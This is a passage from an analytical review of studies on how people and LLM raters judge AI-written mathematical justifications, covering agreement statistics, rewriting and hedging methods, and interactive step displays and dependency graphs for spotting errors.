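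For mathematics, the best evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose doctoral-level annotators often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong but agreed far more often that a solution had no error. The first three annotators were unanimous on 95.9% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems and 80.1% of those to Omni-MATH problems, both around 30 percentage points higher than for flawed solutions. Some of that gap is expected, because annotators who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about which step contains the first error. In under 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad problems, the annotators agreed that a solution was sound although its final answer was wrong. Presumably they all missed the error, even though they had a reference solution.

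LLMs can also do the step-by-step marking, with people checking the marks. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) asked people with bachelor's or graduate degrees to check such marks on long mathematical solutions. The raters approved 66.8% of the marks from GPT-4o and 96.3% of those from o1, an early reasoning model. This is encouraging for LLM checkers, but the raters could see the model's reasons for each mark, which may have swayed some of them.

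### Cohen's kappa

To compare LLM raters with people, Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance:

> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. If each rater accepts half of the answers, random verdicts would match half the time. If the raters actually agree on 75% of the answers, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

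The three LLM raters judged all 40 items in each setting, both with an immediate "Yes" or "No" and after some reasoning. Their averages were:

| Setting | LLM verdict | κ with people | LLM accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Immediate | 0.065 | 0.550 | 0.836 |
| Answer only | After reasoning | 0.481 | 0.850 | 0.836 |
| Answer plus justification | Immediate | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.809 |
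| Answer plus justification | After reasoning | 0.488 | 0.908 | 0.809 |

Zhu and colleagues picked the mode with the highest κ in each setting, so their LLM raters reason only in the answer-only setting. They based this choice on 40 competition problems but kept it for all later measurements, including those on GSM8K and on factual questions.

The evidence for this pairing is weaker than it appears. The κ of 0.065 largely results from how the researchers picked the items. They took ten from each cell and defined the cells by LLM raters' immediate answer-only verdicts. In a sample chosen this way, the verdicts are correct on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so they carry no information about which answers are right. People who were correct 84% of the time could hardly have agreed with them. Much of the rise in LLM accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848, which Zhu and colleagues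 take as a sign that justifications help weaker raters, is probably another case of regression to the mean caused by the same selection.

In the answer-plus-justification setting, immediate verdicts agreed with people only slightly better than verdicts given after reasoning (0.501 against 0.488), and one of the three raters, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed better when it reasoned first. A better argument for using immediate verdicts is that their accuracy was closer to the participants' accuracy.

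How good is a κ of about 0.5? The people and the LLM raters were both usually right, so they would often have agreed even if their mistakes had nothing in common. For the answer-only setting with reasoning, and assuming that each side accepts about half of the answers, unrelated mistakes would give:

> both right: 0.836 × 0.850 = 0.7106
>
> both wrong: 0.164 × 0.150 = 0.0246
>
> κ ≈ (0.7352 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.47

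The observed value was 0.481. When the justification is shown, the same calculation gives 0.43, compared with an observed 0.501. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from LLM raters and people both judging correctly, and these numbers give little evidence that they fall for the same wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how well two people agree with each other, although they aimed for at least three people per item in each setting. If two people's mistakes were unrelated, their agreement would be only about 0.45 in the answer-only setting, so the LLM raters may already agree with people as well as people agree with one another.

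### The case for LLM raters

Using LLM raters to test new kinds of justification depends on something like the following argument:

1. Human verdicts on every version of every justification would cost too much.
2. On original justifications, LLM raters and people reach similar verdicts.
3. They do so partly because they miss the same errors, and not only because both are usually right.
4. The similarity extends to other problems and other readers.
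5. The similarity survives when someone rewrites the justification.
6. **Therefore** a rewriting method that raises v_bal for LLM raters will also help people.

Premise 1 is partly true. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on two mathematics benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. Collecting one human verdict per answer in each setting would require 5,600 verdicts, or 350 sessions like the ones above at about RMB 70 each. That is expensive but feasible. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people for a single experiment in *Critical or Compliant?*. Detecting small effects takes many more verdicts, however. A study would need about 3,100 in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.7 points. LLM raters seem a sensible way to screen a long list of methods, provided that people then test the methods that score best.

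The kappa results support premise 2 but don't settle premise 3. Park and colleagues offer some support for premise 3, though their material was moral dilemmas with pictures. They planted errors in chains of reasoning and showed the same chains to people and six models. People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions, where a necessary step was missing. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains with no planted error. The models also had the most trouble with omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Omissions, such as leaving out the discount in the pens problem, seem to be hard for both people and models to catch.

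Premise 4 looks doubtful as a general claim. At about 85% accuracy, the LLM raters resemble undergraduates who passed a mathematics screening test rather than Palod and colleagues' participants, who scored 53.8% when they saw only the answer. Those participants also benefited from explanations in a way that the undergraduates apparently did not. Studying how a justification serves people like them would require a different stand-in, perhaps a much weaker model.

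People and models can also agree on a verdict but disagree on the reason for it. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared Claude Sonnet 5 with native speakers of eleven languages on 179 model solutions to word problems. Both had the reference answer, and they agreed almost perfectly on whether the solution's answer was correct (κ = 0.932). For the 142 solutions that the people marked wrong, both also judged whether the model that wrote the solution had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed on 50.7% of these, close to the 45.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.093).

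A bad translation caused part of the trouble. In one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions omit the spots. Of 32 solutions to two versions of this problem, Claude marked 27 as dropping a detail, while two separate groups of native speakers marked 4 and 8. One speaker remarked that the text never mentioned spots. If only LLMs had rated the solutions, this error in the benchmark would have been mistaken for a failure of the models being tested.

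When Zhu and colleagues' LLM raters see the justification, they give no reasons, so their ratings don't show what they checked. A person and an LLM rater could both reject the $17 solution even though only the person checked the discount. In that case, a rewrite that makes the discount easier to check might help only the person.

### Do the verdicts carry over to rewritten justifications?

Premise 5 has the least support. The 19 participants read justifications only in the model's original wording, so the agreement of 0.501 was measured on the kind of text that a rewriting method is meant to replace.

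Rewriting often changes how confident a text sounds, and people and models may react differently to that. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges were biased against answers with markers of uncertainty, whereas human judges were not. The human judges were 87.3% accurate on both plainly and emphatically worded answers, but they had a reference answer, which probably kept tone from affecting them. Park and colleagues' participants had no reference answer, and confident wording reduced the share who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. It barely changed their agreement with the model's verdict or their trust in it.

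A difference of this kind could produce a gain in v_bal that people don't share. Zhu and colleagues' main rewriting method for mathematics adds doubts to the justification, ideally where the answer is wrong. If an LLM rater rejected any answer with a doubt attached, and a person had learned to skim past phrases like "this may be inconsistent", then adding doubts mostly to wrong answers would raise v_bal for the LLM rater but not for the person. The LLM raters also have no time to reason, which could widen the difference, because a warning is more useful to a rater that must reply at once than to a student who has spent a minute or two on the problem.

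Agreement also depends on the prompt. Beesetty gave a second set of native speakers the same 142 solutions, and they agreed with the first set at a κ of 0.659 on the cases where both gave a definite label, so people could answer the question about dropped details consistently. Beesetty then gave Claude the exact instructions the people had received. Its agreement with the second set of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where everyone gave a definite label. Similarly, Park and colleagues' models caught 31% of omissions under a general prompt and 79% under one that listed the kinds of error, with the same rate of false alarms. Since changing the instructions can change agreement this much, changing the justification might too.

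Training a model to write solutions for an automated checker also made its solutions easier for human contractors to judge in 45 seconds. This result comes from training rather than rewriting, but it shows that an improvement measured with a model as the judge can also help human judges.

A direct test of premise 5 would be feasible. A study would need about 860 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in human accuracy from 81% to 86%. About 108 participants could provide these if each judged eight original and eight rewritten justifications. That is fewer than the 125 people in Zhou and colleagues' study of interfaces.

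## Rewording a justification without adding information

A simple way to make a justification easier to check might be to improve its wording without changing its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested this by passing justifications to a rewriter, a model that changes the wording but keeps the final answer. They had some reason to expect this to work because earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong AI answers when the explanation is easier to read, and that interactive layouts help people spot errors. Their rewriter, Tulu3.1-8B, rewrote its own justifications and those of two other small open models, Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

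### Structured, Professional and Simplified

Zhu and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of three styles:

- **Structured:** The rewriter breaks the reasoning into numbered steps, with exactly one calculation, factual claim or deduction in each. If the original skips a calculation or an assumption, the rewriter adds it as a separate step.
- **Professional:** The rewriter uses one term for each concept, keeps the language formal and links the steps with words such as "therefore" and "since".
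- **Simplified:** The rewriter cuts filler, restatements of the question and values that the text has already given, but keeps every distinct step.

All three prompts forbid changing any value or the conclusion. Applied to the wrong solution to the pens problem, the Structured prompt might produce this:

> 1. The shop sells pens in sets of 3, so 12 pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 sets.
> 2. Each set costs $2, so 4 sets cost 4 × $2 = $8.
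> 3. The discount is 25% of $20, which is $5.
> 4. Maya pays $8 − $5 = $3.
> 5. Maya's change is $20 − $3 = $17.

Step 3 now shows what the 25% is a percentage of. But the reader still has to check the question to see that the $20 is Maya's note, and has to know that a discount applies to the price. The mistake is also now among four steps with correct arithmetic instead of two.

That is the best case, because the rewriter has to work out where the $5 came from. The prompt asks for missing assumptions but also forbids new reasoning, so a cautious rewriter might write "The 25% discount is $5", which is no easier to check than the original. If the solution had left out the discount, numbering the steps wouldn't reveal the gap, because there would be no step to expand.

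The other two styles could make this error harder to see. A Professional version might read "Since a 25% discount applies, the reduction is $5; therefore, Maya pays $3", where the connectives imply a link that doesn't hold. A Simplified version might read "Discount: $5. Price: $3. Change: $17." This version omits the 25% because the question already gives it, which removes the reader's cue to check the discount.

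### Effects on v_bal

The table gives v_bal for the original justifications, as judged by the same three LLM raters, and the change after each rewrite.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Professional | Structured | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 0.773 | −0.040 | −0.047 | −0.080 |
| GSM8K | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.757 | −0.023 | −0.030 | −0.059 |
| GSM8K | OLMo2-7B | 0.736 | −0.015 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
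| MATH500 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.763 | +0.028 | +0.012 | +0.002 |
| MATH500 | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.778 | −0.003 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| MATH500 | OLMo2-7B | 0.734 | +0.026 | +0.030 | +0.020 |

On GSM8K, every style lowered v_bal for every model, and Simplified was always the worst. The results by cell show where Llama3.1-8B's score fell:

| Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K | FP | TN | FN | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.562 | 0.781 | 0.809 | 0.938 |
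| Professional | 0.376 | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Structured | 0.383 | 0.841 | 0.742 | 0.937 |
| Simplified | 0.372 | 0.805 | 0.668 | 0.923 |

Rewording did most of its harm in the FP cell, which holds the wrong answers that raters had first accepted. Raters rejected 56% of these answers after reading the original justifications, but only 37% to 38% after reading the rewritten ones. Their acceptance of right answers in the TP cell hardly changed. So the raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Among answers they had first accepted, the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 0.50 to 0.32 in the Structured style.

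The Simplified style also did badly on right answers that raters had first rejected (the FN cell), where its score fell by 0.141 for Llama3.1-8B, 0.106 for Tulu3.1-8B and 0.059 for OLMo2-7B. Perhaps the cuts removed material raters needed to follow a correct argument.

The FP cell is small, though. If it holds half of Llama3.1-8B's wrong answers, a fall of 0.18 means that each rater missed about four more mistakes. All three styles are also compared with the same set of original scores, which could be high by chance. That doesn't seem to explain the falls, because Zhu and colleagues report FP scores for these models' original GSM8K justifications in other tables too, and for each model all three rewrites score below every one of those figures. Rewriting seems to lower FP scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

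On MATH500, by contrast, raters caught more wrong answers from all three models when the justifications were in the Structured style, in both the FP and the TN cells. For Llama3.1-8B and Tulu3.1-8B, however, they also rejected more right answers, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. OLMo2-7B improved in all four cells, and its v_bal rose from 0.734 to 0.764. But its original justifications score 0.765 elsewhere in the paper, so the gain is no larger than the difference between the paper's two measurements of the original justifications.

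### Hedging the least confident answers

A rewriter can also change how sure a justification sounds. If the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, then adding doubt to its least confident answers should put most of the doubt where it belongs. Zhu and colleagues used three measures of confidence:

- **Token likelihood:** How probable the model found each token of its response, given everything before it. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means higher confidence.
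- **Stated confidence:** A score between 0 and 1 that the model gives when asked how confident it is in its response.
- **P(true):** The probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

For a response of *n* tokens, the first and third measures are:

> NLL = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]
>
> P(true) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

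The second formula, which is the common version, removes any probability the model gives to other words. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) uses it.

Zhu and colleagues ranked the responses by confidence and had the rewriter make the bottom *k*% sound uncertain without changing their information or conclusions. They measured v_bal for values of *k* from 0 to 100. The tests covered MATH500 and two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but not GSM8K. The best *k* was usually 0% or 100%, and it typically raised v_bal by less than 0.02 compared with leaving every response unhedged.

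To see why the position of the peak matters, suppose that a hedge raises the raters' rejection rate by 0.10 in every cell, whether the answers are right or wrong. Hedging every answer then leaves v_bal unchanged, as does any uniform shift towards rejection. A perfect confidence measure would rank all the wrong answers below the right ones. Tulu3.1-8B gets about 51% of MATH500 wrong, so at *k* = 51% the rewriter would hedge every wrong answer and no right one. The FP and TN cells would each gain 0.10, raising v_bal by 0.05. At higher *k*, v_bal would fall back as the rewriter hedged right answers too.

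With a measure that has nothing to do with correctness, the bottom *k*% is in effect a random sample. On average,

> v_bal(k) = (1 − k/100) × v_bal(0) + (k/100) × v_bal(100)

This is a straight line, and a sloping straight line always peaks at one end. Zhu and colleagues therefore read the peaks at 0% and 100% as a sign that the confidence measures don't identify the wrong answers.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. If hedges helped raters reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, hedging everything would be at least as good as hedging selectively, however good the measure. Checking whether the curve rises above the straight line between its ends would give better evidence. When the whole gain is under 0.02, the location of the peak may also be mostly noise, because with four cells of about 50 answers, 0.02 is only four changed verdicts per rater.

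A more direct test is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Published results vary widely by model and task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found values of 0.47 to 0.52 for the stated confidence of four small models on factual questions. One of them gave an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, which leaves little room for right and wrong answers to score differently. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(true) scored 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports values of 0.92 to 0.96 for stated confidence and P(true) in two larger models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet. That test used 99 trivia questions, of which DeepSeek got only about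 nine wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, hedging by confidence could work better with larger models than with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Even in small models, token probabilities seem to carry some signal about whether a mathematical solution is right. Ma and colleagues followed the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B through its GSM8K solutions. The averages for right and wrong solutions were similar at first and then diverged, with the wrong ones becoming less probable. The tokens of the final answer were much less informative. This makes sense in the pens problem, where the model will give $17 a very high probability once it has written "$20 − $3 =". Any lower probabilities would have come earlier, at the discount.

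Hedges may also help people more than they help LLM raters. Steyvers and colleagues gave participants explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". With ordinary explanations, participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. When the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' discrimination improved for all three models. This was a simulation on existing data, using multiple-choice and trivia questions that most participants couldn't answer themselves. The researchers also chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which made the hedges more informative than they would be in ordinary use.

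A well-placed hedge shows the reader how confident the model is, which the working does not. But it doesn't make the discount any easier to check, and neither does a bare note that reads "this is wrong".

### Choosing the best of five solutions

A system can also generate several solutions and show the one that looks best, rather than rewriting one. Zhu and colleagues drew five candidates for each question and picked one by length, number of steps, one of the three confidence measures or the model's own choice. No rule reliably raised v_bal across models and benchmarks. Taking the shortest solution on MATH500, for example, raised it by 0.051 for OLMo2-7B and lowered it by 0.104 for Tulu3.1-8B. Taking the solution with the most steps was the most promising rule for mathematics. It raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.047 for all three models on MATH500, but lowered it for two of them on MMLU-Pro. These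 figures come from a single LLM rater. They also don't isolate the effect of the justification, because picking a different solution can change the answer too. The token-likelihood rule shows a change of exactly zero in both accuracy and v_bal for every model on MATH500, which looks like an error.

In the same experiment, picking the candidate with the highest P(true) raised accuracy on MATH500 by 4.0 points for Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B and by 8.8 points for Tulu3.1-8B. This confidence measure must therefore carry some information about which answers are right, at least among several attempts at one question. It may be less useful for comparing answers to different questions, which the hedging experiment required.

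### Can presentation alone help?

Changing how a justification is presented, without changing the information in it, can help people judge it. Zhou and colleagues kept the content of solutions the same and found that people judged 80.6% to 85.6% of them correctly in interactive layouts, against 73.5% in plain text. Those layouts go well beyond rewording, but the result suggests that Zhu and colleagues' conclusion, that changes in presentation alone do not help raters catch errors, is too strong as a general claim.

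The results may differ because the raters were models. A person reading a dense paragraph without scratch paper has to remember what each number stands for, and may lose track of whether $20 was the price or the note. Numbered steps make this easier. An LLM rater can draw on the whole text when it answers "Yes" or "No", so numbered steps presumably help it much less. If so, a null result with LLM raters is weak evidence about whether the Structured style would help a student.

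Layout also affects models more strongly than people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type). Four of the five LLM judges chose the markdown version in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. This preference could make LLM raters accept more of the wrong answers in the FP cell. But it can't fully explain the GSM8K results, because the Structured style also made raters accept fewer right answers from Llama3.1-8B and Tulu3.1-8B in the FN cell.

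Polished formatting does not necessarily fool a capable judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired professionally formatted wrong solutions to grade-school problems with correct solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution in 97.6% of pairs, and two open models did so in 95.2% and 91.2%. Comparing a wrong solution with a correct one is easier than judging a single solution on its own, as Zhu and colleagues' raters had to. But the result suggests that some of the loss on GSM8K could be specific to small raters that must answer immediately.

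The rewriter is the other weak point. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote all of the rewrites, and Zhu and colleagues report no check that it kept the original errors intact. Suppose it turned "The 25% discount takes off $5" into "After the discount, the pens cost $3". The final answer would be the same, but the false amount would be gone. Raters would then be judging a justification with less information, and the experiment would not have tested presentation alone.

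There is some evidence that models introduce false or altered claims when they rewrite text. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a much larger model, was given a reference solution and had to correct students' faulty solutions. It often left the first error in place and added false deductions later so that the working would reach the reference answer. A style rewriter has a different task, but it too must make the steps lead to a fixed answer. Outside mathematics, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked models to restyle written claims without changing their meaning. Four researchers judged only 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, although they often disagreed with each other (κ = 0.25).

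Smoothing might also explain why the styles did more harm on GSM8K than on MATH500. Tulu3.1-8B can solve most GSM8K problems, so its rewrites may often drift towards the wording of a correct solution. It solves only about half of MATH500, so there it may mostly copy the solution it is given. This is a guess, and one result suggests that the rewriter is not the only cause. The same model raised v_bal on both benchmarks when it first compared each solution with other attempts and was instructed to point out possible errors.

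A simple control would separate the two explanations. A short program could split each justification into numbered sentences without changing the wording. If v_bal still fell on GSM8K, the layout would be the cause; otherwise, the rewriter would be the likely cause. Showing people the same numbered versions would then test whether the layout helps readers who, unlike the LLM raters, have to keep track of the quantities in their heads.

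## Interactive step displays and dependency graphs

Zhou and colleagues built three web displays that help readers keep track of the quantities in a solution. In each one, a left-hand panel holds the question and a short summary of its quantities, and a right-hand panel holds the solution. Every quantity keeps the same colour throughout. The displays differ in how they present the steps:

- **Stepwise text:** The solution is in ordinary sentences and appears one step at a time. Buttons move forwards and back.
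- **Pseudo-code:** Each step is a line of simple code, such as `discount = 0.25 * note`, and a panel tracks the value of every variable. The reader can run the lines one by one, as a programmer does when debugging.
- **Graph:** Each quantity is a node, and lines that stand for operations join it to the results computed from it. The graph runs from left to right, with some text underneath.

A graph of the wrong pens solution would contain these links:

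> 12 pens, 3 per set → 4 sets
>
> 4 sets, $2 per set → $8 price
>
> 25% off, **$20 note** → $5 discount
>
> $8 price, $5 discount → $3 to pay
>
> $20 note, $3 to pay → $17 change

In the correct graph, the line to the discount starts at the $8 price. Here it starts at the $20 note. A reader who knows that discounts apply to prices can notice this without redoing the arithmetic. A graph could also expose a solution that forgot the discount, because the 25% would have no line leaving it. It would help less with an arithmetic error like $20 − $6 = $16, where all the links are correct.

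Drawing the graph can add information as well as rearrange it. The sentence "The 25% discount takes off $5" leaves out the price used to calculate the $5, but the graph must include a line from that price. If the line starts at the wrong price, $8, the graph shows $5 as 25% of $8, and a rater can catch the error more easily than in the original sentence.

### From a tagged solution to a web page

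Zhou and colleagues started with GSM8K solutions to which Li and colleagues had added one error each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged each solution's facts, steps, formulas, calculations, variables and final answer, and marked the wrong step with a separate tag. Zhou's team designed a template for each format that set its layout and controls. A language model then combined the tagged solution with a template to write the finished page.

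This produced 2,000 pages, with 500 solutions in each of the three interactive formats and in plain text. Of the 500 solutions, 450 contained an error (50 for each of nine kinds) and 50 were correct. Each had four to seven steps.

Since every format starts from the same tags, the reasoning should be the same in each. But the tags don't record which quantities each result depends on, so the model that writes a graph page has to work out the links itself. Zhou and colleagues don't describe checking whether the finished pages preserved every error, or whether any format made the errors more obvious than intended.

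### The study of 125 undergraduates

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and dropped four whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400. Each participant used one format and judged ten solutions without a time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of error. Participants who marked a solution incorrect also had to name the wrong step.

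| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on both accuracy measures, though stepwise text only barely (p = 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for steps). The interactive formats' verdict scores did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than stepwise text. No two formats differed significantly in time.

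Some of the printed statistics are wrong. The researchers report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time, using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranked scores across several groups. Three different outcomes would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The researchers also report a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, which is impossible. U compares two groups by counting one for each pair in which the first group scores higher and a half for each tie, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. These errors don't change the percentages, but they are a reason for caution about p-values close to 0.05.

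### Scoring 90% by rejecting everything

Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, a participant who marked all of them incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Suppose a reader rejects a share *R* of solutions regardless of whether they are correct. The expected score is

> 0.9 × R + 0.1 × (1 − R) = 0.1 + 0.8R

This gives 73.5% when *R* is 79.4%, and 85.6% when *R* is 94.5%. The graph's gain in verdicts could therefore have come entirely from making people more suspicious.

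Suspicion alone improves error localisation much less, because a random guess among four to seven steps finds the wrong one only 14% to 25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% is therefore much better evidence that the displays helped people see errors. However, Zhou and colleagues don't say whether an error that a participant missed counts as a failure to localise. If it does, suspicious readers could still score slightly higher by continuing to look for a fault.

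Localisation also doesn't measure false alarms. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so each format has about 31 verdicts on correct solutions, too few for a useful comparison. A balanced design covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions per person, which Zhou and colleagues thought would tire participants. That seems reasonable, but false alarms matter a good deal to someone using a model that is usually right.

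The paper's appendix breaks down verdict accuracy by kind of error. Accuracy was higher with the interactive formats than with plain text for most of the nine kinds, but the differences between formats were not significant for any of them. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit extends across kinds of error, but each format has only about 31 verdicts per kind, which is too few to support that. In a sample of that size, even the full 12-point gap between plain text and the graph would be only 1.2 standard errors. So it remains unknown whether a graph helps more with a misapplied discount than with a slip in subtraction, as the pens example would suggest.

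### Which feature helped?

The plain-text page had no summary, colours or playback buttons, so the study compares sets of features and doesn't test each one separately. Stepwise text improved localisation by 13.2 points without a graph, compared with 19.1 points for the graph, so a graph doesn't seem essential for most of the gain. Pseudo-code improved it by 14.0 points while showing all its lines together, so revealing one step at a time doesn't seem essential either.

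The three formats share the summary, the side-by-side panels and the colours. The summary is a plausible cause of the gain. For the pens problem, it would list the 25% discount and the $20 note as separate items, so a reader could compare them with the solution without rereading the question. But the plain-text group never saw this extra text, so some of the gain may not come from layout.

Colour alone looks like a poor explanation. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question before answering and highlight key facts in both the question and the answer. They then asked 63 students to each judge ten answers to school mathematics or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

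| | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62.4 s | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| With highlights | 47.3 s | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Highlights made people faster but also more willing to accept answers, especially wrong ones. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17.4-point drop in accuracy on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, and the 5.7-point gain on right answers is less than one. At these rates, if nine in ten answers were wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, people would score about 58% with highlights and 73% without.

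Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise a user's overall accuracy. By their figures, this would happen once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. But the user would accept answers more quickly and catch fewer errors, which defeats much of the purpose of checking.

The pens problem suggests why this might happen. If the 25% has the same colour in the question and in step 2, the reader can see that the solution used the discount. The colour doesn't show what the 25% was taken from, but the reader may take the match as confirmation that the step is right. A line from the $20 note to the discount would show what the 25% was taken from.

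### Premise links

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, used similar links to help models check solutions. They link each step to its premises, the earlier steps needed to verify it. If *F* is 1 when a step can be verified from a given set of steps and 0 when it can't, then the premises *P*ᵢ of step *s*ᵢ satisfy two conditions:

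> F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1
>
> F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0, for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

The premises are enough to check the step, and all of them are needed. In the pens problem, the step that works out Maya's change depends on the amount she pays. A checker with that amount and the question doesn't need the number of sets or the size of the discount.

The method first has a model read the solution up to a given step and list that step's premises. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises only. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and premises to find every step that is sound in itself but depends on a faulty premise, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. The last step of the wrong pens solution is an example.

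Models are fairly good at finding premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them in GSM8K solutions and 90% in MATH solutions. It also listed some unnecessary premises, but these do less harm than missing ones, because a step can't be verified without all the premises it depends on.

The next table gives the share of steps that a model labelled correctly when it saw all the earlier steps and when it used only the premises it had identified. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the original solutions, and GPT-4o inserted errors into some of the correct ones. The reference labels came from o1-preview.

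| Checker and benchmark | Earlier steps used | Solutions with natural errors | Solutions with inserted errors | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | All | 53.8% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | Premises | 65.2% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | All | 50.9% | 68.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | Premises | 70.1% | 76.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | All | 46.9% | 60.3% | 90.6% |
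| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Premises | 52.2% | 59.8% | 51.0% |

Premise links helped GPT-4o with flawed solutions on both benchmarks but made it do somewhat worse on correct MATH solutions. The drop was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which mislabelled about half of the steps in correct MATH solutions. This may be partly because the premise method checks arithmetic and logic separately and flags a step that fails either check, while the baseline uses a single label. The two methods therefore differ in the number of checks as well as the context.

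Much of the improvement comes from identifying accumulation errors, which are steps that depend on an earlier faulty step, rather than from finding the original errors. In GSM8K solutions with natural errors, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 44.9% on accumulation errors, but only from 48.2% to 55.1% on steps with an error of their own. Llama-3.1-70B improved more on the latter, from 60.9% to 75.3%. A display for people could still use the accumulation labels, for example to grey out everything that depends on a faulty step.

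In the table, inserted errors were much easier for models to label than natural ones, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that tests with inserted errors give too optimistic a picture. Zhou and colleagues used only inserted errors in their undergraduate study. If such errors are also easier for people, the displays may help less with the mistakes that models really make.

### Other displays tested on people

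In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested people on errors the model made itself. Eighty online participants judged four GSM8K answers from Llama-3.3-70B, two right and two wrong. The answers appeared either as ordinary text or in an interactive display, where each step states its goal, premises and result, and clicking on a reference highlights the steps it depends on.

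The linked format didn't help participants judge the answers. They judged 62% correctly with it and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that isn't significant (the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 5). With the linked format, 13 of 37 people recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of 43 with ordinary text. Yet people rated the linked format as more useful and easier to use.

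Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit, since the linked solutions used about three times as many tokens, though some of these were tags. The model also generated the two versions separately, so the groups may have faced different mistakes. Even so, this study is the closest thing to a replication of Zhou and colleagues' result with natural errors and a balanced set of answers, and its findings are not encouraging.

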